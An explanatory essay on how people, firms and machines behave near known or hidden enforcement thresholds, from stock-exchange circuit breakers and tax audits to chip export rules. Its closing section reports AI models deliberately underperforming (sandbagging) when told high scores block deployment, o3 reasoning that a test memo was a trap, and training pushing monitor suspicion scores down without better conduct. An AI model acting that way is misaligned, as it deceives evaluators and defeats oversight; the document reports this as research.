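But another bias may work in the opposite direction. Under the current rules in Deutsche Börse's *Protective Mechanisms*, an interruption begins when the next trade would fall outside the permitted range, and that trade does not go ahead. Suppose the threshold is a 3% fall, a stock is down 2.6%, and the next order would trade at 3.1% down. The last recorded price is the one at 2.6% down, so the records omit the half-point drop that caused the interruption. If the rule worked the same way in 2011–15, recorded price changes near the threshold would be smaller than the moves traders were trying to make. This would not explain why trades became less frequent.

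If fear of an interruption had driven prices too far, they should have tended to reverse in the auctions, once traders had a few minutes to think. Prices reversed in 50% of Xetra auctions and in a smaller share of those in Madrid. Clapham and colleagues consider the Xetra figure a sign that earlier moves were exaggerated, but a randomly moving price would also reverse about half the time. The auctions therefore give little sign of a magnet effect on either exchange. The case for a cooling-off effect is weaker, because it rests mainly on the slowdown.

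### How secret the hidden thresholds were

Clapham and colleagues needed the German thresholds for their analysis, so they estimated them. For each interruption, they used the furthest the price had moved from the last auction price in the preceding 15 minutes as the static threshold. They tested the method in Madrid, where they could check the estimates against the true values, and more than 81% were within 0.25 percentage points.

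In Frankfurt, 65% of the estimated thresholds were between 2.9% and 3.0%, so a trader who guessed 3% without knowing anything about the stock would have been close most of the time. Traders could also learn from past interruptions, since the typical German stock had about one a month in the sample. Clapham and colleagues suggest that professional traders' ability to work out the thresholds may be why disclosure seemed to have no effect. These thresholds were easier to learn than most hidden ones because so many stocks had nearly the same one.

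Traders did face some uncertainty that the researchers did not. The researchers studied past interruptions, while traders had to predict the next one, and Deutsche Börse regularly adjusted each stock's threshold to its recent volatility. When it expected turbulence, it could also declare a "Fast Market" and widen the price ranges. Traders could see that a Fast Market was in force, but thresholds they had inferred on calmer days would no longer apply. They may therefore have known least about the thresholds on the days when interruptions were most likely.

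Small investors seldom have the data or experience to estimate thresholds. Secrecy may therefore have left them uninformed while doing little to keep the thresholds from professionals, who are most able to trigger an interruption on purpose. Clapham and colleagues argue that publishing the thresholds could put investors on a more equal footing.

The two exchanges also differed in ways that matter for a magnet effect. Interruptions lasted more than twice as long in Madrid, so traders there had more reason to fear them. If trading had been calmer before interruptions in Frankfurt, the reason could have been the shorter wait rather than the secret thresholds. Madrid's thresholds were also wider, so a stock had to make a larger and rarer move to reach one. Madrid would therefore be expected to have fewer interruptions, as it did, and the number of interruptions can't be used to tell whether published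 thresholds invited manipulation.

There may also have been no magnet effect for secrecy to remove, since investors have little reason to rush to trade before such short interruptions. No one has tested whether secrecy would help with a halt that lasts the rest of the day.

### From hidden to published

Xetra's thresholds are no longer secret. Deutsche Börse announced in its *T7 Release 14.0 Final Release Notes* (2025) that it would publish them with or after a software release planned for November 10, 2025, and its reference data now gives the dynamic and static price ranges for every stock. Wiener Börse, Vienna's exchange, uses the same trading system and has made a similar change. An earlier version of its web page *Volatility interruption* gave only a range of possible values for each group of securities. The exchange now posts a file with the actual values for each security, which it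 reviews at least once a month.

These changes make a better test possible. A researcher could measure how trading in the minutes before an interruption on Xetra changed once the thresholds became public, then subtract any change over the same period on an exchange that had always published its thresholds. The exchange, the companies and the two-minute minimum would be the same in both periods, which was not true of the comparison with Madrid. Professionals probably had good estimates of the thresholds already, so the researcher should look for a difference in small investors' orders.

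European regulators have also been moving toward disclosure. After the 2022 energy crisis, the European Union amended its markets law to require trading venues to publish the principles behind their circuit breakers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafted the detailed rules in its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025). Venues that reject orders outside a price range would have to publish that range. For trading halts, the required disclosures include the reference price and the minimum length of the halt, but do not explicitly include the threshold.

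ESMA had also wanted venues to publish information at least once a year on how their circuit breakers had been triggered. Some respondents warned that very detailed information could help manipulators, and several feared that the public would misread it. ESMA dropped the requirement and asked venues to report to national regulators instead. FIA and FIA EPTA, two associations that represent trading firms, supported the draft in their response and favored more transparency about how venues calibrate circuit breakers.

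The same draft makes an exception for the limits that trading venues set on how many orders each member can send per second, to keep their systems from overloading. Venues would have to publish their policies on these limits but not the specific numbers. ESMA may have had other reasons for this exception, but it fits the difference between crowds and single agents. A trading firm decides how many orders it sends, so it could easily stay just below a known limit.

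### Leaving the halt to an official

An exchange can also let an official decide when to stop trading instead of setting a fixed threshold. Subrahmanyam's *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995) addresses this choice. It cites a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who argued that a government free to decide each case on its merits can get worse results than one bound by a rule, because people anticipate its decisions.

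The same argument applies to trading halts. An exchange may want investors to believe that it will rarely halt trading, so that they don't rush to sell. But once a panic starts, the official in charge may decide that a halt is the best option left. Investors who expect this will rush to sell whatever the exchange has promised.

Discretion lets an official consider why a price is falling and refuse to halt trading when someone seems to be pushing the price on purpose. But investors can still try to anticipate a halt. If an official has usually stopped trading after falls of 6% to 8%, investors will become nervous as a fall approaches 6%. To them, the official's judgment is much like a threshold drawn at random from that range, except that nobody has announced the range or promised to keep to it.

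None of the circuit breakers in Clapham and colleagues' survey depended on an official's discretion to start. The survey covered only mechanisms that respond to price changes, so it left out halts that officials call for other reasons, such as important company news. Corwin and Lipson (2000) studied halts in individual stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, where officials made such decisions. According to Clapham and colleagues' summary, volatility rose after the halts, and fewer orders were on offer around them. Officials tend to stop trading when they expect trouble, so these results don't show that discretion works badly. They also don't show whether traders saw the halts coming.

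Officials still have some control over automatic circuit breakers. They declared the Fast Markets on Xetra and manually ended an interruption if the price was still far outside its range when the auction was due to finish. The Madrid exchange reserved the right to change the threshold for one stock or the whole market, and it widened the range for the bank Bankia to 30%. The European draft rules would require venues to warn the public where such adjustments are possible. A published threshold may therefore change when traders are most interested in it.

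### Random times and random thresholds

Exchanges randomize the timing of auctions rather than the triggers. In the survey, 11 of the 17 volatility interruptions ended at a random moment. On Xetra and in Madrid, the random period lasted up to 30 seconds, and in Lima up to two minutes.

A random ending makes it harder for traders to mislead others with an order they plan to cancel. Suppose someone places a large buy order during a two-minute auction to make the stock look popular. If the auction always ends after exactly two minutes, they can cancel at the last instant. If it ends at a random moment in the following 30 seconds, waiting ten seconds into that period to cancel carries a one-in-three risk that the auction ends first and the order is filled. Canceling before the random period starts avoids this risk but gives other traders 15 seconds on average to react.

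Random endings also help researchers because they make some auctions last longer than others for reasons unrelated to the market. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, used these random differences in auctions after trading suspensions in July and August 2011 to estimate how an auction's length affects later trading. In the Frankfurt and Madrid data, a few extra seconds did not significantly change how much volatility fell on either exchange. On Xetra, however, the supply of orders near the current price held up better after longer interruptions.

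The start of the trading day can also be random. Hauser, Kamara and Shurki studied the effects of random opening times on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange. As with a random ending, traders can't be sure of acting at the last moment before the exchange sets a price.

A random ending does not make the threshold itself random. If a stock is down 2.8% and its published threshold is 3%, traders know exactly how much further it has to fall to start an interruption. They are unsure only whether the interruption will last 120 seconds or 150. A random ending can discourage manipulation during the auction, but it barely reduces traders' reason to sell before the interruption.

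No exchange in the survey reported drawing its thresholds at random, and there is no well-known case of an exchange doing so. All 47 circuit breakers on the stock markets surveyed used thresholds set in advance. An exchange that randomized its thresholds might have trouble defending the results to its customers, since two stocks could fall by the same amount and only one stop trading. The European draft rules would also require venues to be able to justify their thresholds and to base changes on statistical data where they have it.

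A random threshold would make investors fear a halt over a wider range of prices. Suppose the exchange secretly draws a threshold between 2.5% and 3.5% each morning, with every value equally likely. When the stock is down 2.5%, a further fall of 0.1 percentage points has a 10% chance of triggering a halt. If trading continues until the stock is down 3.0%, the same fall has a 20% chance, and at 3.3% it has a 50% chance. Nervous investors would have reason to sell earlier than with a fixed 3% threshold, but there would be no single price at which everyone expected trading to stop.

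Randomizing the threshold might make little difference to most investors, because they can't predict the price anyway. Suppose a stock's price changes over the next hour have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Drawing the threshold from a range one point wide adds a second source of uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.29²), or about 1.04 points, so investors are only about 4% less certain how close the price will come to the threshold. This may be another reason why keeping thresholds secret seemed to matter so little in Frankfurt. The threshold's exact position matters much more to a trader who can push the price to it.

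Ackert and colleagues came closest to a trial of random thresholds. In their laboratory markets, a card draw decided whether a large price move would stop trading. But every market with a circuit breaker used the draw, so there was no market with a fixed threshold for comparison.

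## Taxpayers, firms and auditors facing a known enforcement threshold

A firm largely controls the revenue it reports to the tax office, so it can keep that figure just below a threshold, like the agent in the single-agent model. Economists have looked for this kind of bunching around many tax and regulatory thresholds, and in a few studies they could also determine whether people changed what they did or only what they reported.

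### How economists measure bunching

Since 1995, a special unit for large taxpayers in Spain's tax office has monitored firms that report more than about €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates and paperwork are the same on both sides of the threshold, but the unit has more auditors per firm and more experienced ones. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied 285,570 firms that reported between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

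To estimate how many firms would have reported each level of revenue without the threshold, they sorted the firms into revenue bins about €60,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. They left out the bins around the threshold, where firms may have responded to it. This excluded range began at €5.7 million. They raised its upper end until the number of firms missing above the threshold roughly matched the excess below it, since each firm that moves below the threshold means one fewer above it.

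The average response is then

(excess firms below the threshold / firms expected per bin) × width of a bin.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms per €60,000 bin, and there are 157 more firms below the threshold than it predicts. The extra firms must have come from above the threshold, where a range of 1.57 × €60,000, or about €94,000, would contain 157 firms. The average response is therefore about €94,000.

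The counts in this example are invented, but the €94,000 figure comes from Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez. It is about 1.6% of revenue and is an average across firms that moved below the threshold and firms that did not. The paper's estimates imply that about two thirds of the firms expected just above the threshold were still there. The firms that moved lowered their reported revenue by an average of between €276,000 and €520,000.

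### What can mislead the estimate

The smooth curve is a guess at what the distribution would look like without the threshold. If firms would have clustered there anyway, the method still counts them as responding to it. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) points out that even a precisely measured spike may show little about behavior if most of the spike would exist without the policy.

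Round numbers often cause such spikes, but they don't seem to explain the clustering below the Spanish tax-audit threshold, which was originally one billion pesetas. The excess is spread over a range of revenues below the threshold instead of forming a single spike. It also appears in every year of the data, including the years after Spain adopted the euro, when the threshold was no longer a round number (€6,010,121).

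Measuring how strongly people respond to a threshold is harder than showing that some of them respond. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, showed that researchers cannot infer the strength of people's response to a tax from the amount of bunching unless they make assumptions about how people differ. A hundred extra taxpayers below a threshold could be a large share of a small group near it or a small share of a large group. Researchers cannot observe which, because the threshold itself changes how many taxpayers are there.

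A curve can fit the data well and still give a wrong estimate of the excess near a threshold. People who aim for a threshold often miss it slightly, which spreads the excess over a wider range and can contaminate the data used to fit the curve. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) gives an example in which the polynomial fits perfectly but gets both the excess and the underlying distribution wrong.

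Changes over time also make bunching harder to estimate. A charity that holds back its growth this year starts next year smaller, so its past responses affect where it would be without the threshold. Other organizations may drop out of the data instead of moving below the threshold, which leaves a gap above it with no matching excess below. In *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, Marx (2018) followed the same charities over time and found that the standard methods had overestimated bunching among them.

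### Did Spanish firms sell less or hide more?

Because a count of firms can't answer this, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what firms reported spending on materials and wages.

If firms really reduced their revenue, those just below the threshold would include unusually productive ones, which need fewer materials and less labor per euro of revenue. Spending on both, as a share of revenue, should then jump up at the threshold. If firms only hid revenue, their spending would be large relative to the revenue they reported, so both shares should jump down. A third possibility is that firms also overstated their spending on materials to reduce their tax and paid some wages in secret to avoid payroll tax.

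| What firms below the threshold do | Materials' share of revenue at the threshold | Wages' share of revenue at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Jumps up | Jumps up |
| Hide revenue only | Jumps down | Jumps down |
| Hide revenue and misreport both costs | Jumps down | Jumps up |
| Observed | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The pattern fits misreporting and rules out a pure cut in production, though firms may also have cut production somewhat. Firms with few employees may also find it easier to stay below the threshold because fewer people know about the hidden sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because firms in industries with more employees per firm did not bunch less. However, that comparison is between industries, and firms within an industry may still differ in this way.

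Comparing industries is more useful for finding out what firms feared. In construction trades, transport and metal manufacturing, where firms sell mostly to other businesses, the average response was €110,000 to €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels it was €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so an auditor can compare those records with the seller's. A restaurant's cash sales leave much less to check, so extra auditors are less of a threat. Restaurants may well evade more tax than metal manufacturers, but they have less reason to care which side of the threshold they are on.

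Firms showed no sign of bunching below a different revenue threshold, under which their corporate tax rate would be five percentage points lower. Many apparently worried more about scrutiny from auditors than about losing a tax break.

A firm with €8 million in revenue can also stay below the threshold without hiding any sales, by splitting into two companies that report €4 million each. Spain's tax office has described firms doing this. The reported revenue is then correct, but the office no longer sees the two companies as one €8 million business.

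Firms well above the threshold reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% for those below. The gap persists far from €6 million, so it can't come only from firms that moved. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that monitoring works and that Spain should extend it to smaller firms. Inflation and growth were already pushing more firms over the threshold, which stayed fixed in money terms, as the early circuit breakers were fixed in points. The number of firms above it rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, while the unit's staff hardly grew.

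### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat measured misreporting by sending someone to take a second reading, whereas researchers in Spain had to infer it from the accounts.

Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who test their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known for strictness may lose customers. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

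*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

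The published standard for particulates, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Near the end of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues also commissioned back-checks at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors.

| Particulate readings | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | New system, auditors | New system, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the standard | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

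Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the standard, while back-checks found that 59% did. The back-check readings also did not bunch just below the standard of 150, as the auditors' reports did. They would have if factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the standard at a level that most of them could just meet. The auditors' reports alone could not have ruled out either explanation.

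Auditors also seldom reported very low readings, even where the back-checks found them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the standard was cheaper than measuring and documenting very low emissions. If so, some of the bunching came from auditors who did not take measurements at clean factories.

Under both systems, factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their equipment more cleanly that day, so this does not explain why audits and back-checks agreed much better under the new system. Auditors who worked under both systems reported higher pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

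Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The factories then reduced their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a factory's electricity, for readings far above the standard.

The regulator achieved this while keeping the threshold public and fixed at 150. The 20% chance of a back-check was also public, and only the choice of which readings to check was unpredictable. The experiment can't isolate the effect of this unpredictability, because the researchers introduced random assignment, higher pay and back-checks together. The parts probably depend on each other. Factories that could still choose their auditors would keep looking for lenient ones, and better-paid auditors could go on inventing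 readings if there were no back-checks.

### Why German drivers bunch only a little

German speeding fines rise in steps. Until 2009, driving 20 km/h over the limit outside towns cost €30, while driving 21 km/h over cost €63.50 and a penalty point. Drivers know the rules fairly well. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) reports a survey of about 1,000 drivers, in which around half correctly placed each step they were asked about. Of those who admitted to speeding, 85% said they would stay just below a step.

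The effect was much smaller on the road. Traxler and colleagues examined about 155,000 speeding tickets from stretches of Autobahn with a limit of 100 km/h. They found 36% more tickets than a smooth curve would predict just below the step at 25 km/h over the limit, and 42% more just below the one at 30. They found no excess at 40, 50 or 60 km/h over. On single-lane roads, where a traffic-monitoring system recorded all cars, ticketed or not, bunching was even weaker, and there was none at the speed limit itself.

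Most of the spike in tickets at 129 km/h, just below the step at 130, comes from the way police round speeds. They round the measured speed down, subtract 3% as a tolerance and round down again, so cars measured at 133 and at 134 km/h both appear on tickets as 129. Traxler and colleagues still found a real excess after correcting for this, but it was far smaller than the spike in the uncorrected data.

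The tolerance also makes the steps harder to aim for. Only about a third of drivers who had heard of it knew how it worked. Speedometers add more error. The law lets them show up to 13% more than the true speed, so a driver who sees 130 km/h may be going only 115. The single-agent model predicts that errors like these spread people out below a threshold, so some drivers may be responding to the steps without bunching near them.

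A driver's incentive to stay below a step is also smaller than the increase in the fine, because the increase has to be multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a driver puts that chance at one in a thousand on a given trip, staying below a €63.50 step saves an expected six cents or so. Drivers who go 40 km/h over the limit probably think the chance is very low or enjoy speed very much. They already risk losing their license for a month, so a somewhat higher fine makes little difference to them.

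Drivers still responded to enforcement, but not very precisely. In February 2009 Germany raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit. The share of cars going that fast fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, although other things may have changed over the same period. Fast driving was also less common at times and places where police often checked speeds. Looking only for bunching would have missed most of this response, because a driver who slows from 128 to 110 km/h doesn't add to the number of cars just below a step.

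### Laboratory taxpayers with a known audit threshold

Economists can test audit rules in a laboratory more easily than a tax office can test them on the public. Participants earn money, report their income and pay "tax" on what they report. Under a threshold rule, the office audits every report below a certain income and none above it. In 1985, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde showed that such a rule can work better than auditing at random.

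To see why, suppose five people earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. The tax rate is 30%, and anyone caught cheating pays the missing tax plus a 50% fine. The tax office can afford two audits. If it picks two people at random, each faces a 40% chance of an audit, so evading a dollar of tax costs 60 cents on average. People who care only about money therefore report nothing, and the office collects $54,000 in tax and fines on average.

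Now suppose the office announces that it will audit everyone who reports less than $50,000. The two poorest people report their true income because they are certain to be audited. The other three report exactly $50,000. The office again audits two people, but it collects $63,000, and people report 70% of their income instead of none.

Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) tested rules of this kind on real people, who are usually more honest than those in the example. People complied far more when their chance of an audit depended on what they reported than when audits were random, even at a rate of 50%. A threshold rule raised compliance the most but required many audits.

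The example also shows the rule's drawbacks. The richest person hides half her income without risk, and the reports bunch at $50,000. To make her report more, the office has to raise the threshold and audit more people. Everyone it audits is poor and honest, so the audits uncover no hidden income. An office that judged its auditors by the money they recovered would be tempted to stop auditing low reports, and people would soon stop reporting honestly. Braverman and Garg's decision-maker faces the same temptation with a randomized rule.

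The advantage of a threshold rule comes from letting people avoid an audit by reporting enough, not from certainty itself. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told participants in advance whether they would be audited. Those who expected an audit reported more, those who knew they were safe reported less, and overall compliance fell. Drivers in Lazear's model likewise speed wherever they know there are no police.

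How audits are chosen also affects what people learn from being audited. In laboratory experiments with random audits, people often report less after an audit because they believe another is unlikely to follow soon. Economists call this the "bomb-crater effect", after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. When a higher report makes an audit less likely, people who are audited tend to learn to report more.

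### A hidden camera threshold and a secret tax score

In 2014, police in Říčany, a town near Prague, decided to send speeding tickets only to cars measured at 14 km/h or more over the limit, and kept this threshold secret. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars through the town's camera zones over four years. Speeds did not bunch just below the threshold, even among local cars that passed the cameras often. If drivers had gradually worked out the threshold, bunching would have grown over time.

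After drivers got a ticket, the share of their trips above the speed limit fell from about 30% to 20%, and when they slowed down, they mostly drove just below the limit. The effect lasted at least two years. Drivers did not try to find out how much speeding the police would tolerate. Dušek and Traxler argue that keeping the threshold secret made tickets more effective, because drivers treated a ticket as a warning about speeding in general. Repeat offenders were an exception, slowing down only a little after their first ticket.

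However, drivers did not bunch below 23 km/h over the limit either, where a published law more than doubles the fine. The cameras measure average speed over several hundred meters, which is hard to control exactly. Drivers might therefore not have bunched at 14 km/h even if the police had announced that threshold.

The best-known secret rule in tax enforcement is the formula that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to score tax returns. Since around 1970, its computers have used this formula, called the discriminant function (DIF), to estimate how likely an audit of each individual return is to change the tax owed. Staff review the highest-scoring returns and decide which to audit. The IRS develops the formula from detailed audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. After researchers sued for access to IRS data, Congress passed a law in 1981 that lets the agency withhold its selection standards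 if disclosure would seriously harm enforcement.

Drivers passing the Czech cameras at least know their own speed, but taxpayers see neither their own score nor the score that would attract attention, which in practice depends on how many returns the staff can handle. Taxpayers also learn very little from experience, since the IRS now audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns a year. Tax guides publish average deductions for each income level so that readers can avoid claiming an unusual amount. A large tax-preparation firm could learn more by comparing the returns of thousands of clients.

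Nobody outside the IRS has a good estimate of what the secrecy achieves. Every taxpayer has faced the same hidden rule for decades, so there is no comparison group, and outsiders cannot count the returns just below a value they don't know. Overall compliance is a poor guide. The IRS estimates that from 2014 to 2016 Americans misreported about 1% of wages, which employers also report, but 55% of income that nobody else reports or withholds tax from. The low figure for wages is due more to employers' reports than to the score. The high figure for other income shows that much evasion persists despite the secret score, though there might be more if the formula were public. Such income is also poorly reported in Italy and Denmark, where the undeclared share may well exceed 40%, according to DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022).

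### Chips designed to fall under US export thresholds

A company that designs a product can place it relative to a threshold more exactly than a driver or a taxpayer can. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied to a chip only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation).

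The A100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, reached 600 gigabytes per second and scored 4,992 on computing power. Nvidia needed to get below only one threshold. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, scored more than three times the computing threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

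In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange threshold and tightened the rule on computing power. It also began to measure computing power per square millimeter of chip, to stop companies from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. Some chips with a score of 2,400 or more now needed a license or advance notice. Nvidia designed new products for these thresholds too.

| Chip for China | First offered | Measured quantity | Threshold | Chip's value |
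|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022 | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| H800 | 2023 | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D | 2023 | Computing power | 4,800 | About 4,700 |
| H20 | 2024 | Computing power | 2,400 | 2,368 |

The H20 came within 1.4% of the threshold. Unlike the Gujarat auditors' readings, its score was accurate, and Nvidia really had limited the chip's computing power, to about 15% of the H100's. But Nvidia made up for some of this in ways the rule did not count. The H20 exchanged data with other chips at the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, and it read from its own memory about a fifth faster than the H100 did. Memory speed often matters more than computing power for running a finished AI model, so the H20 was far more useful for that purpose than one would expect from its score.

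A company that designs a product to sit just under a threshold risks the regulator moving the threshold. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock and orders. In July the government changed course and said it would grant licenses.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy further. It had generally refused licenses for advanced chips, but it would now consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule thus covered memory speed, the feature that had made the H20 so useful. The MI325X, from Nvidia's rival AMD, falls just under both thresholds, with a score of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. AMD launched it in 2024,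 more than a year before the rule existed, so it cannot have designed the chip to fit the rule. The department more likely chose the thresholds with existing chips in mind.

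## What AI systems have been observed to do near a known limit

Nvidia's engineers could read the export rules and design chips just inside them. An AI system might also end up just short of a limit because its developers built the limit into its training, because someone told it about a threshold, or because it worked out an undisclosed threshold and stayed below it. There is good evidence that training can have this effect, some evidence that models respond to thresholds they are told about, and almost none that they infer thresholds for themselves.

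### Training an agent under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Some rewarding actions are dangerous, so developers often measure a cost as well, such as the number of collisions, and set a limit on it. The problem is then to

maximize *R* subject to *C* ≤ *d*,

where *R* is the total reward the agent can expect in one attempt at the task, *C* is the total cost it can expect, and *d* is the limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for testing such agents, call this the most widely adopted approach in the field.

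A common way to solve the problem is to put a price *λ* on each unit of cost. This gives an expression called the Lagrangian,

*L* = *R* − *λ* × (*C* − *d*), with *λ* ≥ 0.

The training program searches for the behavior that maximizes *L* at the current penalty weight. It raises the weight when *C* is above *d* and lowers it when *C* is below *d*, but never below zero.

Suppose a delivery robot that accepts an expected cost of *C* can earn a reward of at most 4*C* − 0.04*C*². With no limit, it accepts a cost of 50 and earns 100. If the limit is 25, the outcome depends on the price as follows:

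| Price *λ* | Cost that maximizes *L* | Reward | Next change in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | Up |
| 1 | 37.5 | 93.75 | Up |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | None |
| 3 | 12.5 | 43.75 | Down |

The price settles at 2, where the cost equals the limit. If the limit were 60, the price would stay at zero and the robot would stop at 50, because the limit would not constrain it.

When a limit binds, stopping short of it gives up reward. Suppose the robot behaves cautiously, with a cost of 15 and a reward of 51. If it behaved as though there were no limit in two of every seven attempts, its average cost would rise to the limit of 25 and its average reward to 65. The same kind of mix improves any behavior that leaves part of the limit unused, so the best behavior uses all of it.

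In this method, the training program uses *d* only to set the penalty on cost. The robot doesn't have to know about either one and may see only its sensor readings. A final cost close to *d* is therefore not evidence that an agent is aware of a monitor or trying to avoid an intervention. Similarly, if developers reward a model for getting low suspicion scores from a monitor, training can push its scores below the threshold whether or not its conduct improves.

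The limit also applies to an average, so it does not produce bunching in individual attempts. If the robot's cost is normally distributed across attempts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, half of all attempts will exceed 25 and 31% will exceed 30.

### Measured costs in simulated tasks

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, an early set of tests for such agents in which simulated robots move to a goal or press buttons while avoiding hazards. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in two of these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that uses an adjustable penalty like the one above, always ended up at the cost limit. The paper's own algorithm, which had no information about the limit, earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in one of the tasks while keeping its cost within the acceptable range.

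An agent's cost could match the limit by coincidence, so it helps to move the limit and see whether the cost changes with it. *HASARD* (2025) did this with a set of tasks in a first-person video game. PPO-Lagrangian kept to each limit and earned less reward when the limit was tighter. A simpler algorithm, which subtracted costs from the reward with a fixed weight, also traded reward against cost, but it was not guaranteed to stay within the limit.

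In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with a cost limit of 25. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, usually repeating the training ten times, and averaged its final cost over 128 attempts. None of the seven safety algorithms they compared performed best on every task. They counted an agent as safe if its cost was below 25, so a cost of 24 counted the same as a cost of 5. Readers need the costs themselves, or costs as a multiple of the limit (as in *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023), to see whether agents settle at the limit.

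The equations describe the best possible agent, which training does not always produce. In HASARD, PPO-Lagrangian's cost fluctuated around the limit because the algorithm constantly adjusted the penalty for cost. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the limit was only 0.5, PPO-Lagrangian failed to settle in two simple tasks, probably because it adjusted the penalty too slowly. Another algorithm finished roughly within the limit in both tasks, although these results average only three training runs.

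One algorithm in HASARD, PPOSauté, adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes, which comes closer to giving the agent information about the limit. The agent still exceeded the limit in several tasks, so having this information does not ensure that an agent learns to use it.

### Models told that a high score will count against them

Researchers can test whether a language model responds to a threshold by describing the threshold in the model's instructions, with no further training. The usual test gives the model a reason to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

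*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which a model's stated goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its chain of thought (the text a model produces while reasoning) that it needed to underperform.

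The test comes from a December 2024 study of six models, one of those listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Apollo Research is an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Three of the models did significantly worse when a high score would count against them:

| Model | Accuracy when a high score did no harm | Accuracy when a score above 50% had a penalty |
|---|---|---|
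| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |

The models clearly responded to the warning, but none of them averaged just under the 50% threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much lower than it had to. Claude 3 Opus was already below the threshold and had no need to do worse. o1's average of 62% was still above the threshold, but it could combine two kinds of run. o1 would have the same average if it answered honestly in half its runs, scoring 82%, and scored 42% in the other half. Only the distribution of scores across runs would show whether o1 was aiming for the threshold.

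*AI Sandbagging* reports that both leading and smaller models can be prompted or trained to target specific scores on a test of dangerous abilities. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform tended to favor one answer position instead of avoiding the right answers. On a test with four options, always choosing the same position gives a score of about 25%, wherever the threshold is. A model that does this is responding to the instruction, but its scores don't bunch near the threshold.

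In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published tests of newer models. In one test, OpenAI's o3 read an internal memo saying that the company would withhold models that did extremely well at AI research and make them unlearn their abilities. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* quotes o3's reasoning: "So if my performance surpasses threshold, it's withheld." o3 then concluded that the memo was a trap and probably part of a test.

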